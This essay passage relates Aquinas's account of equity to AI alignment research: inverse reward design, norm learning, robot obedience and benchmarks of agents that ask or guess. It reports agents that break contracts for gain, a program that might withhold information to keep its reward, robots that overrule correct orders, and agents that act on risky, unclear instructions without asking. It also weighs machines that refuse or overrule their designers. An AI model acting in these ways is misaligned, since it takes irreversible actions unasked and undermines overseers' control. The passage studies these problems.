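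In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek (2024) thinks a machine might meet a minimal definition of virtue, as a stable and reliable disposition to use some power well, which improves the agent that has it. Human virtue in the full sense also involves emotions, a grasp of first principles and a freely chosen ultimate end, and for Aquinas it belongs to a mind with an immaterial soul. Tabaczek thinks machines cannot have this kind of virtue, but he would still speak of "machine" prudence, for instance in a medical system that makes sound judgements about a patient's treatment.

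Tabaczek also says that one can define the prudence of a community's members by the common good of the whole group. By that standard, the tannery robot falls short of even a machine's version of communal prudence, because it is very reliable at working out what one person wants, not what is good for the group. This objection doesn't depend on whether the robot has a soul or emotions.

Peirats and Arteaga (2026), in *Verdad, prudencia y mediación técnica*, would divide practical reasoning between machines and people, using Aquinas's distinction between its three acts (New Advent, *Question 51. The virtues which are connected with prudence*). In counsel we look for possible ways to act, in judgement we decide between them, and in command we put the decision into effect. Aquinas notes that a person can be good at one of these and bad at another, which suggests that different agents might do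 them. Peirats and Arteaga think AI can legitimately help with counsel, because it can find and organise far more information than a person. They think command has to stay with a human being, who has a will and can take responsibility for the result.

Their discussion of judgement bears closely on inverse reward design. They hold that machines have superhuman skill at *synesis*, judgement by the common rules, but lack gnome. Their evidence is that machine learning systems cope badly with data unlike their training data. This accurately describes a literal agent in Lavaland, but it is only half true of an agent that uses inverse reward design. That agent can tell that its designer's reward does not settle how to treat lava, so it can recognise the exception. But it has no higher principle for deciding what to do about the lava, so it falls back on the prior and on whatever degree of caution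 its programmers chose.

Keeping a human in command would not save the river, because that human is the tannery owner. The proposal protects outsiders only if someone other than the owner can also intervene. Peirats and Arteaga look to European law for such outside control, including its requirement that people be able to override high-risk systems. They also warn that a supervisor who approves whatever the machine suggests gives up the responsibility the rule was meant to preserve.

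Some developers are more optimistic about machine virtue. Mares, in *Can AI be a tool for virtue?*, reports that at a conference in Rome in March 2026, Father Jean Gové, an AI researcher, read aloud from the AI company Anthropic's guidelines for its model Claude. The company wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", does not try to define those words, and hopes that Claude's understanding of ethics might one day surpass that of humans. The audience of Thomists laughed. Gové objected that the guidelines do not define the good, rank goods or give an end for good actions to serve, though he hoped they would make Claude "a safer tool".

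Another speaker, Father Alejandro Crosthwaite, objected that "Virtue is not correct output". He meant that a machine can imitate a virtue without having it, and Aquinas would surely agree. But correct output is what matters to the people who live by the river. Tabaczek cites other philosophers who deny that machines can be virtuous but accept that they can behave as a virtuous person would, and that behavior would be enough to keep the water clean.

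### The danger of a machine that overrules its designer

A machine that serves the common good, and overrules its designer when the two conflict, might be more dangerous than one that serves only her. It is still the obvious remedy if the method's fault is that it serves only the designer.

A machine that overruled instructions it judged harmful to others would often be wrong, even if it judged well. Suppose one instruction in a thousand would seriously harm other people, and the machine recognises 99% of these but also mistakes 1% of the harmless ones for harmful. Out of 100,000 instructions, it would rightly overrule 99 and wrongly overrule 999, so about ten in eleven of its interventions would be mistakes. Thousands of copies of the same program would also make the same mistake wherever the same kind of case came up, whereas a citizen who misjudges a law usually makes one mistake in one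 place.

Its mistakes would also be harder to correct. If it is sure it knows the common good, it may treat a new reward from its designer as one more instruction that would harm the community, whereas a machine that uses inverse reward design treats the new reward as evidence about what it should be doing. The tannery owner, by contrast, can do only as much damage as her aims and her robots allow, and courts and neighbours can try to stop her.

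Aquinas was cautious on this point even about people. Kincaid notes that ordinary citizens lack some of the information their ruler has, so they may rely on equity only where the law conflicts with natural right or the common good. In his encyclopedia entry, Finnis points out that rulers and subjects can each be wrong about whether the other is acting justly, so for Aquinas, subjects should be slow to conclude that a government is bad enough to overthrow. Finnis reads Aquinas as presuming that subjects should put up with such a government or disobey it passively, unless there are strong enough reasons to do otherwise.

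A machine can also disobey passively. A robot can refuse to pour waste into the river, and report its refusal, without taking over the tannery. If overruling the designer means no more than this, ten needless refusals may be acceptable to prevent one poisoning. The keeper of the sword also only has to refuse. But the guard at the gate cannot protect the city by refusing to act. If he does nothing, the defenders die outside the walls, and if he opens the gate and has misjudged who is there, the enemy comes in.

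## The view that a community's norms complete an incomplete instruction

A guard who trusts neither his own judgement nor his captain's could ask what the rest of the city would think of him for opening the gate. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2017 paper on inverse reward design, and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield defend a version of this approach in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, which works despite its gaps because law and custom fill them, and they think machines will need the same help.

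### Why contracts leave things out

In economics, a complete contract would state what someone earns for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts are far less complete. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw parallels between the reasons contracts have such gaps and the reasons rewards go wrong.

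| Why a contract leaves something out | Counterpart in reward design |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the case | The designer overlooks something, such as lava |
| Thinking it through and writing it down would cost too much | The engineering would cost too much |
| No court could check whether the parties had kept to the term | Nobody knows how to make a machine learn that reward |
| The parties plan to renegotiate once they know more | The designer plans to revise the reward |
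| The parties expect a third party to settle disputes | The designer expects a third party to fill the gap |
| One side gains from silence | The designer hides information from the machine, or the machine from the designer |

They are least sure about the last row, because designers do not bargain with machines. But a designer may hide some information from a learning program so that it works better in new settings, and a powerful program that expects its reward to be replaced might withhold information to keep the old one.

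Leaving something out of a contract can make it better. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they teach to the test, so a fixed salary may work better even though scores are easy to measure. Similarly, a self-driving car with a strong reward for speed may stop letting other drivers in, a behavior that is much harder to reward than speed.

Inverse reward design was built for the first row. In the fifth row, by contrast, the writer knows about the gap and wants someone else to fill it later, with better information. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of silence in contracts. The parties may have disagreed and left the point open, agreed but thought it not worth writing down, or never considered it. There is no shared intention to recover only in the first case. If two partners own a robot and left a question out of its reward because they could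 not agree on it, there is no single intended reward for a program to infer, so someone outside the partnership has to supply the answer.

### The worker and the vase

The main example in the 2018 paper comes from earlier work by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. Later, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward does not cover vases, so the robot knocks this one over.

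Suppose the owner hires a person on the same terms, at a dollar a box. She walks round the vase. Her written contract doesn't mention vases either, but law and custom add implied terms to it. If she breaks the vase, the owner may deduct the price from her pay or dismiss her, other people may think badly of her, and she may feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they make the deal, so the owner can safely hire her on a one-line contract. The implied terms also protect her, since they don't oblige her to finish the job if the owner locks her out.

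The robot can't learn any of this from inverse reward design, because the training room had no vase, just as the training maps had no lava. A cautious planner would go round the vase, but it would also go round a sheet of newspaper if the training room had none.

The robot could learn more by watching people. Suppose it begins with even odds on whether people in the building punish those who break vases. If they do, 95% of passers-by walk round a vase. If they don't, 40% still walk round it, to keep their shoes dry. After seeing five people in a row walk round, the robot can be 99% sure that people there punish breakages, without having broken anything itself. It has used Bayes' rule, as inverse reward design does, but on evidence that the designer's reward could not provide.

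### Why a penalty for impact fails

Amodei and colleagues considered a simpler remedy, penalising the robot for its impact on its surroundings, but noted that moving boxes is also an impact. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add cases in which the right action changes even though the vase breaks in the same way. The boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, so that nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients themselves might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and reduce their chances of recovery.

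No fixed penalty works. Going round the vase delays the boxes. Suppose the delay does 2 units of harm if the boxes are ordinary and 100 if they hold the medical equipment.

| Boxes | Vase | Cost of going round | What people there expect | Penalty for breakage that would produce this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 2 | Go round | More than 2 |
| Medical | Ordinary | 100 | Break it | Less than 100 |
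| Medical | Sacred | 100 | Go round | More than 100 |

A penalty of 50 gives the right result in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. No penalty works in all three, because the second case needs one below 100 and the third needs one above 100. Even the first two cases can share a penalty only if the designer remembered to make medical boxes worth more. If every box has the same reward, the first case needs a penalty above 2 and the second needs one below 2.

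The designer could write separate rules for ordinary and sacred vases, but those rules would have to be very accurate. LaCroix and Bengio (2020) argue in *Learning from Learning Machines* that anything that maximises a reward within explicit limits tends to end up at one of those limits, much as companies that maximise profit end up at the edge of what is legal, so a slight mistake in the rule leads to real harm. The mathematical result they cite holds exactly only for linear problems, though they think the pattern is wider.

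Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a machine to have a human worker's general ability to predict what the people around it would object to, whatever their norms are. They don't want designers to load a community's norms into the machine, because they consider that as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

### Norms are not preferences

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield understand a norm as a lasting pattern in how a group behaves, and they argue that norms do not reduce to the members' individual preferences. Suppose all ten people in an office would rather not wear ties, but each criticises anyone without one because he expects criticism himself if he lets it pass. A machine that added up their preferences would advise a newcomer not to wear a tie, and his colleagues would then criticise him. Norms may even produce some preferences. The worker may "prefer" to walk round the vase only because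 she has considered how people would react if she didn't.

This view offers a way to resolve the deadlock between the three districts of the besieged city, whose rankings did not combine into one. A community can do without a combined ranking if it has a court, a council or a group of elders whose decisions everyone treats as settling what is allowed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that any such decision will go against some people's values.

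Norms also give the households by the river some protection that does not depend on the tannery owner caring about them. The treatment works costs 2 more than the river, and fouling the water of twenty households does 80 worth of damage. A robot that considers the damages a court might order the owner to pay will use the treatment works if the chance of having to pay is above 2.5%, even if she has truthfully told it that she doesn't care about the households. If the chance is lower, because the spot is remote and nobody is likely to trace the waste, it will use the river.

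*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, deals with this by separating normative competence from normative compliance. Normative competence is the ability to pursue goals in a community while foreseeing and avoiding its sanctions. Normative compliance means keeping to the community's rules even where a violation would probably go unpunished. The essay measures compliance by how many punishable actions a machine takes beyond those expected of a member in good standing, whether or not anyone punishes them. By that measure, the robot should use the treatment works however remote the spot.

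Courts that fill gaps in contracts, however, start with the parties rather than the community. Arbel and Hoffman describe an English test under which a term is part of the contract if the parties would have snapped "Oh, of course!" at a bystander who suggested it while they were bargaining. This is close to Aristotle's question about what the legislator would have said. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential American summary of the law, courts also look first at what the parties probably meant, and turn to community standards of fairness only where the parties had not agreed on anything.

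Usually the two sources give the same answer. Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Lay people were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. They estimate that roughly two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had wanted something unusual. A machine that relies on shared expectations will likewise serve an ordinary designer better than an eccentric one. The experiment reveals less about cases nobody foresaw, because the parties had thought about every hidden term.

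### How well machines learn norms

Several groups have tested whether language models can learn a community's norms by taking part in it. *Normative Modules* (2024), an early attempt, describes agents with an added component that directs their attention to the norms and institutions around them. In a simulated setting, these agents were quicker to find out which institution had authority.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, put a newcomer into a group of agents that discussed difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only with agents that followed a hidden and deliberately silly rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". Newcomers that only remembered earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. Adding a component to infer norms helped a lot, but the results varied widely with the kind of rule and the model.

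Then the researchers gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these along with the real rule, even when doing so hurt their answers. When answers were limited to 200 words and the habit was something like opening with a sonnet, they ran out of room to answer the question. The strongest model's accuracy and its success at following the rule both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when copying has a downside.

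*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place for 200 steps, where a red cross marks anyone who breaks a hidden norm. The newcomer must then carry out errands there without further learning. The 50 norms are arbitrary and cover matters such as which door to use and how to queue. The best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its errand without a violation in 55.3% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44%, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its difficulty lay mostly in learning the norm rather than following it. People reached 88%, though this figure counts only the best of about four attempts at each norm. Stronger models released since then may do better.

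The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and hardly at all from watching others behave correctly. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that it had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It observed other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped the rule only when its own next mistake earned a red cross. In the vase example, a robot like this would ignore the five people who walked round the vase and would have to break one to learn whether that was allowed, which may be tolerable for an ordinary vase but hardly for a sacred one. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that an agent can become only so competent if it can learn a rule only by breaking it.

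Training raised a small model's score on norms it had not seen from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

Both experiments used arbitrary rules so that the models could not rely on text they had already been trained on. Any language model has been trained on text showing that people dislike having their vases broken, so these results matter most for unfamiliar communities and local customs.

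A machine that knows the rules may still break them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language model agents broke incomplete contracts when doing so benefited them, and concludes that compliance will need real institutional incentives. Human workers already have such incentives, because they can lose their jobs and reputations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubted that outside penalties would work the same way on machines. They suggested that designers build in a substitute for guilt, by having the machine count as a loss any action it predicts the community would judge wrongful.

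Law and custom have gaps of their own, so a machine that predicts them will still face open questions. Hadfield and colleagues propose settling these through new bodies called Model Specification Institutions, which would be the third party that the 2018 comparison left unnamed. Panels of citizens and experts, chosen by democratic procedures and not by AI companies, would write standards, collect examples and answer questions that machines send while working. Suppose a local official urges a retailer's purchasing agent to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. A retailers' association could have a published standard against giving in to political pressure. If the official instead accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent could refer the question to a jury, or to a program that predicts the jury's verdict.

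### When the community is wrong

Predicting what a community will punish does not show that the punishment is right. Wynn and colleagues note that group enforcement can sustain almost any arbitrary rule, and it can also sustain an unjust one. Hadfield and colleagues themselves mention that businesses did not always have to serve customers of all races. In a town whose white residents boycotted any shop that served Black customers, a robot shop assistant that predicted sanctions perfectly would have turned those customers away. Aquinas tested every law against the common good, so he could say what was wrong with the custom. A theory that defines good conduct for a machine by what the community accepts makes this much harder.

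The theory behind the 2026 essay requires institutions to have certain qualities, including clarity, generality and neutrality, but only because they keep a social order stable. These qualities don't guarantee a just order, since a clear, general and stable rule can still keep girls out of school.

The essay appeals to Adam Smith, whose standard seems to require more than following a community's norms. Smith thought that a moral person imagines an impartial spectator and avoids whatever deserves blame, even if "it should be blamed by nobody". But the essay's formal measure of compliance counts only violations of the community's own classification. If the town classes turning customers away as acceptable, the robot that does so gets a perfect score. Hadfield and colleagues say that their measure loosely captures Smith's idea, but in this case it doesn't capture it at all.

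Hadfield (2025) answered the objection in *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers. She readily agreed that terrible value systems and terrible communities exist, but called this "the human problem". She argued that it would be "fundamentally undemocratic" for researchers to choose good values and put them into machines, and that the result would not be stable. She also thinks people should decide, through their institutions, whether machines should ever help to change a community's norms.

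This reply is strong against anyone who wants machines to act on their own theory of justice, since that carries the same dangers as letting them overrule their designers. But a machine that leaves the judgement to others still affects the outcome. Hadfield and colleagues want machines to take part in enforcement, for instance by refusing to deal with people who flout the law, because otherwise people would have less reason to obey it. In the segregated town, machines designed this way would join the boycott. The essay also describes ordinary people's refusal to go along with unlawful orders as an important defence of democracy. If machines take over those people's jobs, somebody has to decide when the machines should refuse.

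The democratic reply also depends on who counts as a member of the community. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, contrast letting the people affected decide how AI should behave with deferring to experts on ethics. The first option would give the households by the river a say they lacked when only the tannery owner wrote rewards. It would do less for a minority that the majority can always outvote, or for people the town does not allow to vote. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), including Hadfield, warn in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* that the comparison with contracts can hide conflicts between norms and differences in power, and they would pay more attention to who sets the terms.

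Hadfield and colleagues leave some room for dissent. They want machines to be able to tell a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake, and to explain to the person in charge the likely consequences of following or breaking the norm. The robot shop assistant could then warn the owner that he would lose half his trade if it served everyone, and he could decide to serve everyone anyway. If he chose to keep the trade, the robot would go on turning people away.

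## Whether doubt calls for caution, a question or a departure from the rule

People who want to act on a rule's purpose will sometimes be unsure whether the rule fails in a given case. Aquinas's procedure for such doubt depends on how clear the harm is and whether there is time to ask.

### Evident, doubtful and sudden cases

An objector argues that only the person who makes a law may interpret it, so everyone else should keep to the words. Aquinas replies that someone who follows the lawgiver's intention in a single case is not interpreting the law as such. He may do this when evident harm makes it clear that the lawgiver meant something else. If there is doubt, he should keep to the letter or consult those in charge.

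The same article adds that when following the letter of the law creates no sudden danger, only the ruler may decide what is good or bad for the city, since he has the authority to grant dispensations. When the danger leaves no time to reach anyone in charge, the necessity carries its own dispensation, because "necessity is not subject to the law".

| | Time to consult | No time to consult |
|---|---|---|
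| Evident harm | Unclear: act, or leave it to the ruler | Act on the intention |
| Doubtful harm | Keep to the letter or consult | Keep to the letter |

Aquinas doesn't specifically discuss doubtful harm in an emergency, but with no time to consult the ruler, the only option he leaves is to follow the letter of the law. He is less clear about evident harm when there is time to ask. In the passage on time, he seems to reserve every such decision for the ruler. In *Epieikeia*, however, he says that interpretation is for doubtful matters, and that in obvious cases someone only needs to carry out what is right. On the stricter reading, a guard with an hour to spare must send for the captain even if nobody could disagree that the gate should be opened.

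In inverse reward design, the specified reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that followed it literally would go straight across. A robot that plans cautiously goes around because it is uncertain about lava. Doubt thus makes the robot depart from the letter of its reward, whereas Aquinas's subject, when in doubt, would keep to the letter of the law.

The two defaults differ partly because the letter of the law deserves more trust than the literal reward function. The ruler who ordered the gates shut chose words that cover every night of the siege, and the people inside rely on them. Nobody chose the value that a reward function gives to lava. In the harder Lavaland tests, it came from a formula or classifier fitted to other kinds of ground, so deferring to it would have meant following a value set by accident. A detour is also only a small loss for the robot, while a subject who breaks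 a law on mere suspicion may do harm and make the law less reliable for everyone else.

Avoiding what is unfamiliar works only when there is a familiar alternative. The guard at the gate has none, because he has never before opened the gate to men with the enemy behind them or shut it on them.

### The gate in numbers

Suppose that opening the gate carries an expected cost of 1, because some of the enemy may get in. The defenders' lives are worth either 0 or 5 to the lawgiver, and the guard cannot work out which from the rule. (A value of 0 sounds monstrous, but a lawgiver might have decided that anyone caught outside was already lost.)

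The guard can score the outcomes in two ways. If he counts defenders saved, a shut gate scores 0 and an open one scores the value of their lives minus 1. If he counts defenders lost, a shut gate is a loss equal to the value of their lives and an open one is a loss of 1.

| What he counts | Gate shut | Gate open | Worst case if shut | Worst case if open | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
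| Defenders saved | 0 | −1 or 4 | 0 | −1 | Shut |
| Defenders lost | 0 or −5 | −1 | −5 | −1 | Open |

In both rows, opening is worse than shutting by 1 if the lives are worth nothing, and better by 4 if they are worth 5. Worst-case planning still gives opposite results in the two rows, because the result depends on the reference point.

To choose between the two counts, we have to judge what the city owes its defenders. If we count them as saved when the gate opens, we treat them as already gone and letting them in as a kindness the city can withhold, whereas if we count them as lost when it stays shut, we treat them as people the city still has and would be giving up. Most of us would probably say a city owes more than kindness to men it sent out to fight, but that belief isn't in the rule about the gate, and inverse reward design can't infer it from the rule.

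Taking an average would avoid the problem because the result is the same under either count. The guard should then open the gate if the probability that the lives are worth 5 is above 20%. But the guard would need to know that probability, and the rule does not give it either.

If every plausible value is at least 3, opening is better whether we count defenders saved or defenders lost. Counting those saved, opening is worth at least 2 and shutting is worth 0. Counting those lost, opening loses 1 and shutting loses at least 3. The same holds whenever every plausible value is above 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state in their appendix that, in general, a worst-case planner will choose the option set as the zero point unless the other scores higher under every reward that is still plausible.

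This suggests a way to define evident harm for a machine. If obedience to the letter is the zero point, the planner departs from the letter only when every plausible reward favours departing. Otherwise it treats the case as doubtful and obeys. This is very close to Aquinas's rule for someone who cannot consult anyone. But it also sends the robot into the lava, because the letter requires crossing and some plausible rewards make crossing harmless or better. In unfamiliar cases, the rule is therefore only as safe as following the letter.

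The definition also has a practical weakness, because a planner that samples rewards can miss an unlikely one. If the posterior still gives a 1% probability that the defenders' lives are worth nothing, a machine that draws ten rewards will usually judge the harm evident, and one that draws a thousand will almost certainly judge it doubtful, though neither has learned anything new about the city.

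### How long the guard can wait for an answer

The guard could send a runner to the captain, who knows what the lawgiver wanted. Suppose the two values are equally likely and the guard compares his choices by their average result, measured in defenders saved. Opening the gate at once is worth 1.5. If he asks first, half the time he learns that the lives are worth 5, opens the gate and gains 4. The other half of the time he keeps it shut and gains nothing, so asking is worth 2 on average.

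The defenders may die while the runner is away. If the chance of that is q, asking is worth 2(1 − q), which is better than opening at once if q is below 25%. That threshold is a rough measure of Aquinas's "sudden danger".

A guard who would otherwise keep to the letter of the rule has more reason to ask than an agent whose default is to act, who has to give up something by asking. Keeping to the letter is worth 0, so sending the runner is worthwhile as long as the defenders have any chance of surviving the wait. Asking therefore works well alongside strict obedience, because it reduces the harm that obedience alone would do.

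The captain can settle the guard's doubt only if it is about what the lawgiver wanted. If the guard instead worries that the men outside are enemies in stolen cloaks, he needs someone who can recognise their faces.

### Choosing the most informative question

In 2018, Mindermann and colleagues introduced active inverse reward design, in which a program chooses which questions to ask its designer. It offers the designer a small set of reward functions and asks which works best in the training environment. It then updates its probabilities from the answer, as in ordinary inverse reward design.

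To pick the set, it estimates how much each possible question would teach it:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the average is taken over the candidates w for the intended reward, weighted by their current probabilities. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the designer's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if her intended reward were known. Subtracting the second term rules out questions whose answers are mostly noise.

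Suppose the guard may ask the captain one question. He could ask whether to open the gate for men with the enemy close behind. If the captain values their lives at 5, he says yes 90% of the time, and if he values them at 0, 10% of the time. If the guard thinks both values are equally likely, he has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Knowing the captain's values would reduce that to about 0.47 bits, so he can expect the answer to give him about 0.53 bits of information about those values. He could instead ask which of two equally strong men should turn the key. He is just as unsure of the answer, but knowing the captain's values would not help him predict it, so the answer would give him no information about them.

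In the flight example, ordinary inverse reward design could not determine what Alice thought of overnight flights. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers but weigh price against overnight travel differently. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but she prefers the $8 flight, so the program infers that flying overnight bothers her more than the extra $2 does.

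Comparisons between second-rate options make the method work. Suppose there are five possible rewards, each leading to different behaviour, and the designer never makes a mistake. If she writes a single reward, the program learns only which of the five is best, but if she answers enough questions about pairs, it can learn which of the 120 possible rankings is right.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers in two settings. One was a choice among 100 flights, each with 20 features. The other was a 10 by 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, some "hot" ones to approach and "cold" ones to avoid. Each experiment had 20 questions, and the researchers measured the program's regret in new environments after each answer.

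Questions with only a few options, even randomly chosen ones, began to outperform full inverse reward design after as few as five answers. A large set of options gave the program more information at the start, when it still had to find out which behaviour was best. After that it needed comparisons among the other behaviours, which a designer never provides if she can always pick her favourite. Questions selected to be informative worked much better than random ones.

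Choosing the questions also took little computation. There are about 75 million ways to pick five rewards from a pool of 100, but the program built up each question one reward at a time, which takes about 500 evaluations. The results matched those of a search through 10,000 random questions.

The simulated designers made mistakes according to the formula the program assumed, with the same β, so the experiments show what good questions can achieve when the model of the designer is right. When the program wrongly assumed that the intended reward was a simple weighted sum of features, and it actually depended on combinations of them, the program became nearly certain of its conclusion and still had high regret in new environments. A case could look evident to such a program only because the intended reward was not among those it considered.

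Like ordinary inverse reward design, the method can't learn about anything absent from the environment it asks about. Liampas dealt with this by asking about environments the robot had already encountered in use. Asking a simulated person one question in each of ten environments was enough to identify the intended reward exactly. With a single environment, the program needed about 50 questions to come close to the best performance and never fully identified the reward.

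Liampas also tried asking the person for one overall answer to cover a whole batch of environments, which would have saved them a lot of work. This left the program uncertain, because a reward that is best in some environments may be worst in others, making an overall answer ambiguous. The program learned more from rulings on particular cases, which are also what Aquinas's subject needs from those in charge.

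### When to obey the answer

After consulting those in charge, the machine still has to decide whether to do what they say. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. In the paper's model, a person orders one action at each step, and the robot may carry it out or do something else. The person knows the intended reward but sometimes gives a bad order, and worse orders are less likely.

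If the robot's model of the person is correct, choosing the action with the best average value under the posterior never does worse, on average, than obeying. Blind obedience is just as good only when the person never makes a mistake, in which case the best robot obeys every order. Otherwise it disobeys more as it learns, until it follows only the right orders. Error-prone people gain the most from such a robot in the long run, though it takes longer to learn from them. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

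The conclusion changes if the robot's list of features is incomplete. Suppose a delivery robot can take a quick, cheap route, a slow, expensive one, or one exactly halfway between them in time and cost. Its owner orders the middle route because the other two pass a hospital at night. If the robot knows only about time and cost, no weights can make the middle route better than both of the others. It therefore infers that the order is a mistake and takes one of the routes past the hospital.

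In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than they would have by obeying blindly. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Giving a robot too many features is therefore safer than giving it too few.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proposes a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders even if it disagrees with them. For each one, it then works out whether it would have obeyed if it had considered that order alone and chosen the reward that best explains it, with no prior. Reasoning this way, it would obey any order that is best under some reward it can represent. So if it would have refused many of the ten, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In simulations,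 robots with this check did better when features were missing and no worse when none were.

This is relevant to evident harm because the hospital order looked plainly wrong to the robot. A machine that keeps finding its orders evidently harmful has some reason to doubt its own understanding before it doubts the person giving them. Aquinas's view also supports this, since he expected the letter of the law to fail only in unusual cases.

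Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now. Their argument supports obeying a fresh answer more strongly than obeying an old rule, because in their model the person who gives the order can see the situation. The captain can see it when the runner reaches him, but the lawgiver who wrote the rule about the gate could not. The model also assumes that the robot and the person want the same thing, so it gives no reason to pour waste into a river just because the tannery owner confirmed the order.

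### Whether AI agents ask when they should

Developers of language models also have to choose a default for doubtful instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October 2026 revision, says that models working as agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. This is sensible for small gaps, since users don't want to be asked about every file name, but it depends on the agent noticing which gaps are dangerous.

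Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting old branches of a project or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each job, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target and how much damage a mistake would do. The agents did not have to confirm each step.

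The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread through shared systems and be irreversible. Refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. These figures include vague orders, where greater danger should have made the agents more hesitant, though a dangerous order may need no question if it is perfectly clear.

An unclear target did make agents ask. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete. Danger doesn't point to any missing fact, so it prompts no question. Yet the agents often guessed at unclear targets too. When they acted on the vaguest descriptions, they did the right thing and nothing else 8.6% of the time, compared with 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly.

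Agents differed widely in how often they asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in fewer than 2%. The surrounding software also mattered, since the same small OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's own coding tool as in another.

Unstated restrictions seem to be harder for agents to notice than unclear targets. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the restrictions in 48 tasks. When the restrictions were missing, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but they kept within the intended limits in only 4.7% of runs and completed the task in none of those.

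Equity deals with cases where the words allow something their author would have forbidden. An agent faces such a case when nobody has told it about a restriction. Marking it down for breaking that restriction may seem unfair, but the agents could have asked, and rarely did. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked had received complete instructions. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from zero to 3.2% for missing restrictions. An agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck and may ask for help, but it can carry on without knowing what to avoid.

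An agent can also notice that information is missing and still not ask for it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks and let agents put questions to a simulated colleague. The models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when given all the facts, but only 5% to 39% when they had to find the gaps and ask. The OpenAI models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of one class of failures it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. These models date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

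Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude's questions covered 11% of them when it had no access to the database and 61% when it could explore it. A machine therefore can't ask all its questions at the start, any more than a lawgiver can foresee every case. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that an agent must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe.

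Telling a model to ask clarifying questions does not work well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such prompts either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to help. Training works better. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for each question that uncovered a missing fact and penalised it slightly for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement transferred between database work and programming in both directions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases.

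Some evidence from ordinary use is also encouraging. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that on complex tasks the company's coding agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. But a task's complexity doesn't determine how much harm it can do, since a one-line command can delete the wrong database.

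### Testing whether a machine can tell evident harm from doubtful harm

These benchmarks test whether agents ask and whether they stay within limits, but not whether an agent will break a clear rule when following it would plainly do harm. An agent could therefore do well on all of them and still leave the defenders outside.

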